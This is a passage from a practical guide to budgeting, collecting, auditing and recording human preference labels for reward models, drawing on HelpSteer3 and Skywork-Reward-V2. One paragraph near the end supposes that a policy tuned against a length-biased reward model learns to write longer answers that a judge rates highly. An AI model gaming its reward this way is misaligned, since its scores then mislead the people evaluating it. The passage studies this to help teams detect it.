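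Human labels follow a similar pattern. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, or an average of 33 seconds per judgement. If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, rating five answers costs about 63 cents and comparing all ten pairs costs $2.50 (own calculations). One person can reduce this cost by ranking all five answers in a single sitting, as Ouyang and colleagues had people do for InstructGPT. The person reads each answer once and the ranking implies all ten comparisons, but misreading one answer can spoil the four comparisons that include it.

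### Is richer feedback worth buying?

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (preprint, August 2026) provides the best direct evidence, in its analysis of HelpSteer3. Simple classifiers were trained to predict the majority preference on each pair, first from one annotator's choice alone, then with that annotator's score added, and then with the written reasoning added too. The choice alone carried most of the information.

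The target also favours binary labels because each annotator's choice is one of the votes that determine the majority. If three annotators all chose at random, one annotator's choice would still match the majority 75% of the time and provide about 0.19 of the one bit needed to predict it (own calculation). The result is useful to a team that only wants to know which answer most people prefer, but it doesn't measure whether comments help a model write better answers.

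Comments carried 0.89 bits of information about how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, beyond which answer they preferred. The maximum is 1.58 bits with three levels of strength, and comments shuffled between annotators carried none. But annotators may have just written "much better" in the comment, and a click on a graded scale records the same thing for far less money.

A team may not need human-written critiques to train a reward model that writes its own. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their preference data to train models that write a critique before scoring. The best of these reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best ordinary reward model. The critiques may not explain the gain, because the two models started from different base models. Each judgement from the critique-writing model also takes more than 100 times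 as much computing.

Written feedback is worth paying for when the team needs the comments themselves. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected detailed feedback and edits so that open-ended answers could be improved after the first draft, at inference time.

Short written reasons can also help a team audit whether annotators followed its guidance. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a language model check annotators' reasons for mentions of 24 factors. Reasons close to the intended criteria appeared in 90.1% of cases, style in 5.9% and sycophancy in 1.4%. They take this as a sign that their guidance worked. The result is reassuring about what annotators thought they were doing, but it may understate sycophancy, since few people would write that they chose an answer because it flattered them.

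Collecting reasons for a sample of pairs is enough for this purpose. If a comparison takes four minutes and a reason takes one more, asking for reasons on every pair cuts the number of labels by 20%. Asking for them on a random tenth of pairs cuts it by about 2% (own calculation).

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a team has $60,000 and a human comparison costs $2, which is four minutes at $30 an hour. It can buy 30,000 labels. One sensible division, if prompts and answers are nearly free, is:

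| Use | Pairs | Labels per pair | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, in two rounds | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Held-out audit set | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training pairs | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second labels on a random tenth of the training pairs | 2,000 | 1 extra | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Relabelling and repeated pilot pairs | up to 1,000 | 1 extra | 1,000 | $2,000 |

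Each training pair gets one label because new pairs usually improve a reward model more than repeated labels do, as calculated in an earlier section. Each audit pair gets five. If each label is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, so a good reward model can score higher on the audit. With 1,000 pairs, the team can measure accuracy to within about 3 points, which is enough to detect a bad batch but not to choose between two good reward models.

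The second labels let the team spot a drop in agreement between labels early. Spread over six batches, they give about 330 doubly labelled pairs per batch, enough to measure agreement to within about 5 percentage points (own calculations). The team would see a fall from 70% to 60% within a week.

The number of answers to label per prompt depends on what a prompt costs. When prompts come from user logs, 20,000 prompts with one comparison each cover far more topics than 2,000 prompts with ten. The team can still sample many answers to each prompt and use the selection rules discussed earlier to choose which two to label. If specialist prompts cost $10 each, the $40,000 for training buys 3,333 prompts with one comparison each, or 2,222 with a chain of four comparisons each. The chains are probably the better purchase, because they give 2.7 times as many comparisons with a third fewer prompts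 (own calculation).

A team that uses AI labels for most pairs can also use its human-labelled pairs as examples in the AI labeller's prompt. In the first round of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that relabelling by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the prompt raised it by a further 0.9 points. These pairs should not also serve as the audit set, because the labeller has already been shown their human labels.

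These figures apply only if the team keeps every label it buys. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and the research team together excluded about half of all annotations. At that rate, a team paying $2 per label spends about $4 for each one it keeps.

### Instructions and the pilot

Instructions have to specify which qualities matter, which takes priority when they conflict, and which tasks annotators should skip. The HelpSteer3-Preference instructions list reasons to skip a task, such as a prompt that needs knowledge of events after July 2024, requires an answer of more than 2,000 words, or asks for something the model cannot do, like opening a web page. Without such rules, annotators end up choosing between two responses that both fail the task.

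A reward model can learn to favour what the annotation instructions emphasise. Wang and colleagues asked annotators judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench comparisons where the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2%, barely better than guessing, where the worse answer is. The code answers were also the longest in the data set, so the instruction may not be the only cause. Still, a team that mainly wants working code should ask annotators to judge correctness separately or put it first.

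In the Nvidia project, Wang and colleagues let annotators search the web but banned language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues allowed both web search and language models, which made their annotators' labels much more useful. These tools help most when there is a fact to check. If an annotator copies a model's opinion on a question of taste, the team pays human rates for an AI label.

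The pilot tests the instructions before they become expensive to change. In the first round, five annotators and some members of the team might each label the same 200 pairs, with some pairs repeated in the opposite order. The team then discusses the disagreements with the annotators, rewrites the instructions and tests them on 200 new pairs. The HelpSteer2 team had to clarify during collection whether coherence depends on earlier turns of a conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. A pilot should reveal questions like these for a few thousand dollars.

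A pilot has failed if annotators still disagree about pairs that the team finds easy, or if they finish faster than anyone could read the answers. Rising agreement alone doesn't show that the pilot succeeded. Liu and colleagues note that their detailed guidelines promoted consistency but may have missed minority preferences.

### Buying labels in batches

Most teams buy human labels through a vendor, and Lambert gives a rare account of how this works. Vendors have a limited supply of good annotators and favour large or well-known customers. They often discount the first batches. Work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, must be scheduled weeks ahead, and a team that isn't ready can't always postpone. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The default contract may also prohibit the customer from releasing the data,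 so a team that plans to publish it should settle this first.

In the six-week contract mentioned earlier, the team uses the first batches for calibration and discards more data from them than from later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the team may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts, because the contract is still running.

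Lambert recommends having the training code, the evaluations and the plan for using each batch working before the first delivery, since a team that needs a month to process a batch can't tell the vendor what to change. A cheap trial run with a few thousand AI labels would reveal most of the technical problems. Lambert also says that teams probably waste millions of dollars on labels that are never used in a final model. These claims come from one practitioner's experience, and he describes the collection of preference data as one of the least transparent parts of RLHF.

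Delay also makes the answers outdated. Annotation for HelpSteer3-Preference began in August 2024 with answers from 17 models popular at the time, and Nvidia released the data in March 2025. For a team training its own policy, such data are off-policy from the start. Within a project, each batch should contain fresh answers from the current policy, plus perhaps 50 pairs from the pilot. If agreement falls on the new pairs but holds steady on the pilot pairs, the answers have become harder to judge. If it falls on both, the more likely problem is the annotators or the instructions.

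### Auditing and filtering

Auditing the labels means checking for patterns they should not contain, starting with a preference for one answer position. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference on the scale from −3 to 3 was almost exactly zero overall, but −0.128 for code, in favour of the first answer. This tilt is small, but it is more than six standard errors from zero, so it is not chance (own calculation). Wang and colleagues note that such a tilt can come from the annotators or from better models appearing more often in one position. A team that randomises the order for each annotator can rule out the second explanation.

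The next check is on individual annotators, and it is less precise when the same number of labels is spread across more people. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Its 40,476 released pairs had three to five labels each, which works out to roughly 19 to 32 labels per person. Agreement measured on 25 labels has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not someone who is mildly careless (own calculations). Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators and could have measured each of them precisely, but with so few people, each person's taste has much more influence on the data.

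The team should also compare the topics in the data with the topics its users ask about. In the Skywork pool, 73% of the pairs were requests for information or for help with coding and debugging, while role playing made up only 0.37%. More data of the same kind would do little to improve a product built around fictional characters.

Liu and colleagues removed duplicate pairs, which they defined as pairs with the same conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer. This rule keeps both copies of a pair when two sources prefer different answers. It is better to match pairs regardless of which answer won, and to treat a contradiction as a second opinion. To protect their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues also removed training pairs that shared any run of 13 words or word pieces with a test prompt. They checked by hand and found that about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

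The team should filter after these checks, so that it knows what it is removing. It should settle the filtering rule on pilot data and report what share of each subject and language the rule removes, because a single cut-off can remove more of some groups than others. Even in the released HelpSteer3 data, the variance of annotators' scores was 0.351 for multilingual pairs and 0.166 for code. A filter on disagreement would therefore tend to remove a larger share of the multilingual pairs, whether annotators had labelled them carelessly or the two responses were closer in quality.

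### A small test model, and what to revise

After each batch, the team can train small reward models with and without the new labels and compare them on the audit set. HelpSteer3-Preference shows why the team should test parts of the data separately. A reward model trained on all four subsets scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, while one trained on only the three English subsets scored 79.9% and one trained on only the multilingual subset scored 82.4%.

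A team that stopped there would have chosen the multilingual reward model. Wang and colleagues also tuned policies against three reward models and scored them on Arena Hard, a benchmark with a judge model:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Policy's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 62.4 |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Three English subsets | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Older Nvidia reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |

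The reward model with the best benchmark score produced the smallest gain. Each policy was trained on its own reward model's prompts, so the multilingual policy may have trained on prompts unlike those in the test. Answer length may also matter. When Wang and colleagues lengthened only the wrong answer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. A policy trained against the English model could have learned to write longer answers that the judge also rated highly.

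The test should therefore include a small policy, or at least best-of-n, judged under a second protocol, and someone should read the answers. If the reward model improves but the policy doesn't, the likely causes are stale answers or a feature that annotators over-reward. If neither improves, the team should check the instructions before buying more labels. It helps to change only one thing per batch, because if the wording, annotators and source model all change in the same week, the team can't tell which change worked.

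### Consent, pay and privacy

The two vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI and Translated, completed an ethical review before collection and obtained every annotator's consent to train models on the data. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and local living costs. Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal bad reviews. Wang and colleagues do not give hourly rates, so readers cannot compare the pay with the $18 an hour that Bansal and colleagues paid.

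The prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, so annotators had to skip any task that contained real personal data, such as names, email addresses or device identifiers, even in an earlier turn of the conversation. The team also removed unsafe prompts and answers before annotation, to protect the annotators, and had them skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained on the resulting data has therefore seen few such requests. A team that needs labels on risky requests has to collect them separately, from people who have agreed to see that material.

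### What to record

Later users can only reanalyse what the team stored. The authors of the August 2026 survey could study individual preferences and comments because the HelpSteer3 data include them for each annotator. A useful record for each pair contains:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every label before aggregation | Separating contested pairs from clear ones |
| Ties and "neither is valid" | Fitting a model with ties, and finding bad prompts |
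| The order each annotator saw | Measuring position bias |
| A random code for each annotator | Finding careless or unusual annotators without naming them |
| The model behind each answer, with version and settings | Checking whether labels merely track the source, and how stale they are |
| The version of the instructions and interface, with dates | Separating a change of rules from a change of answers |
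| Removed items, with the reason | Testing whether the filter helped |
| The source and licence of each prompt and answer | Knowing what others may publish or sell |

Teams most often lose the removed items, because a cleaned file looks finished without them. Keeping them takes little more than storage. If items were removed because they contained personal data, the team should delete the text and keep only the number of items and the reason for removal. For licences, Liu and colleagues maintain a file of terms, a list of every source with its licence, and a note on what later users must do to comply.
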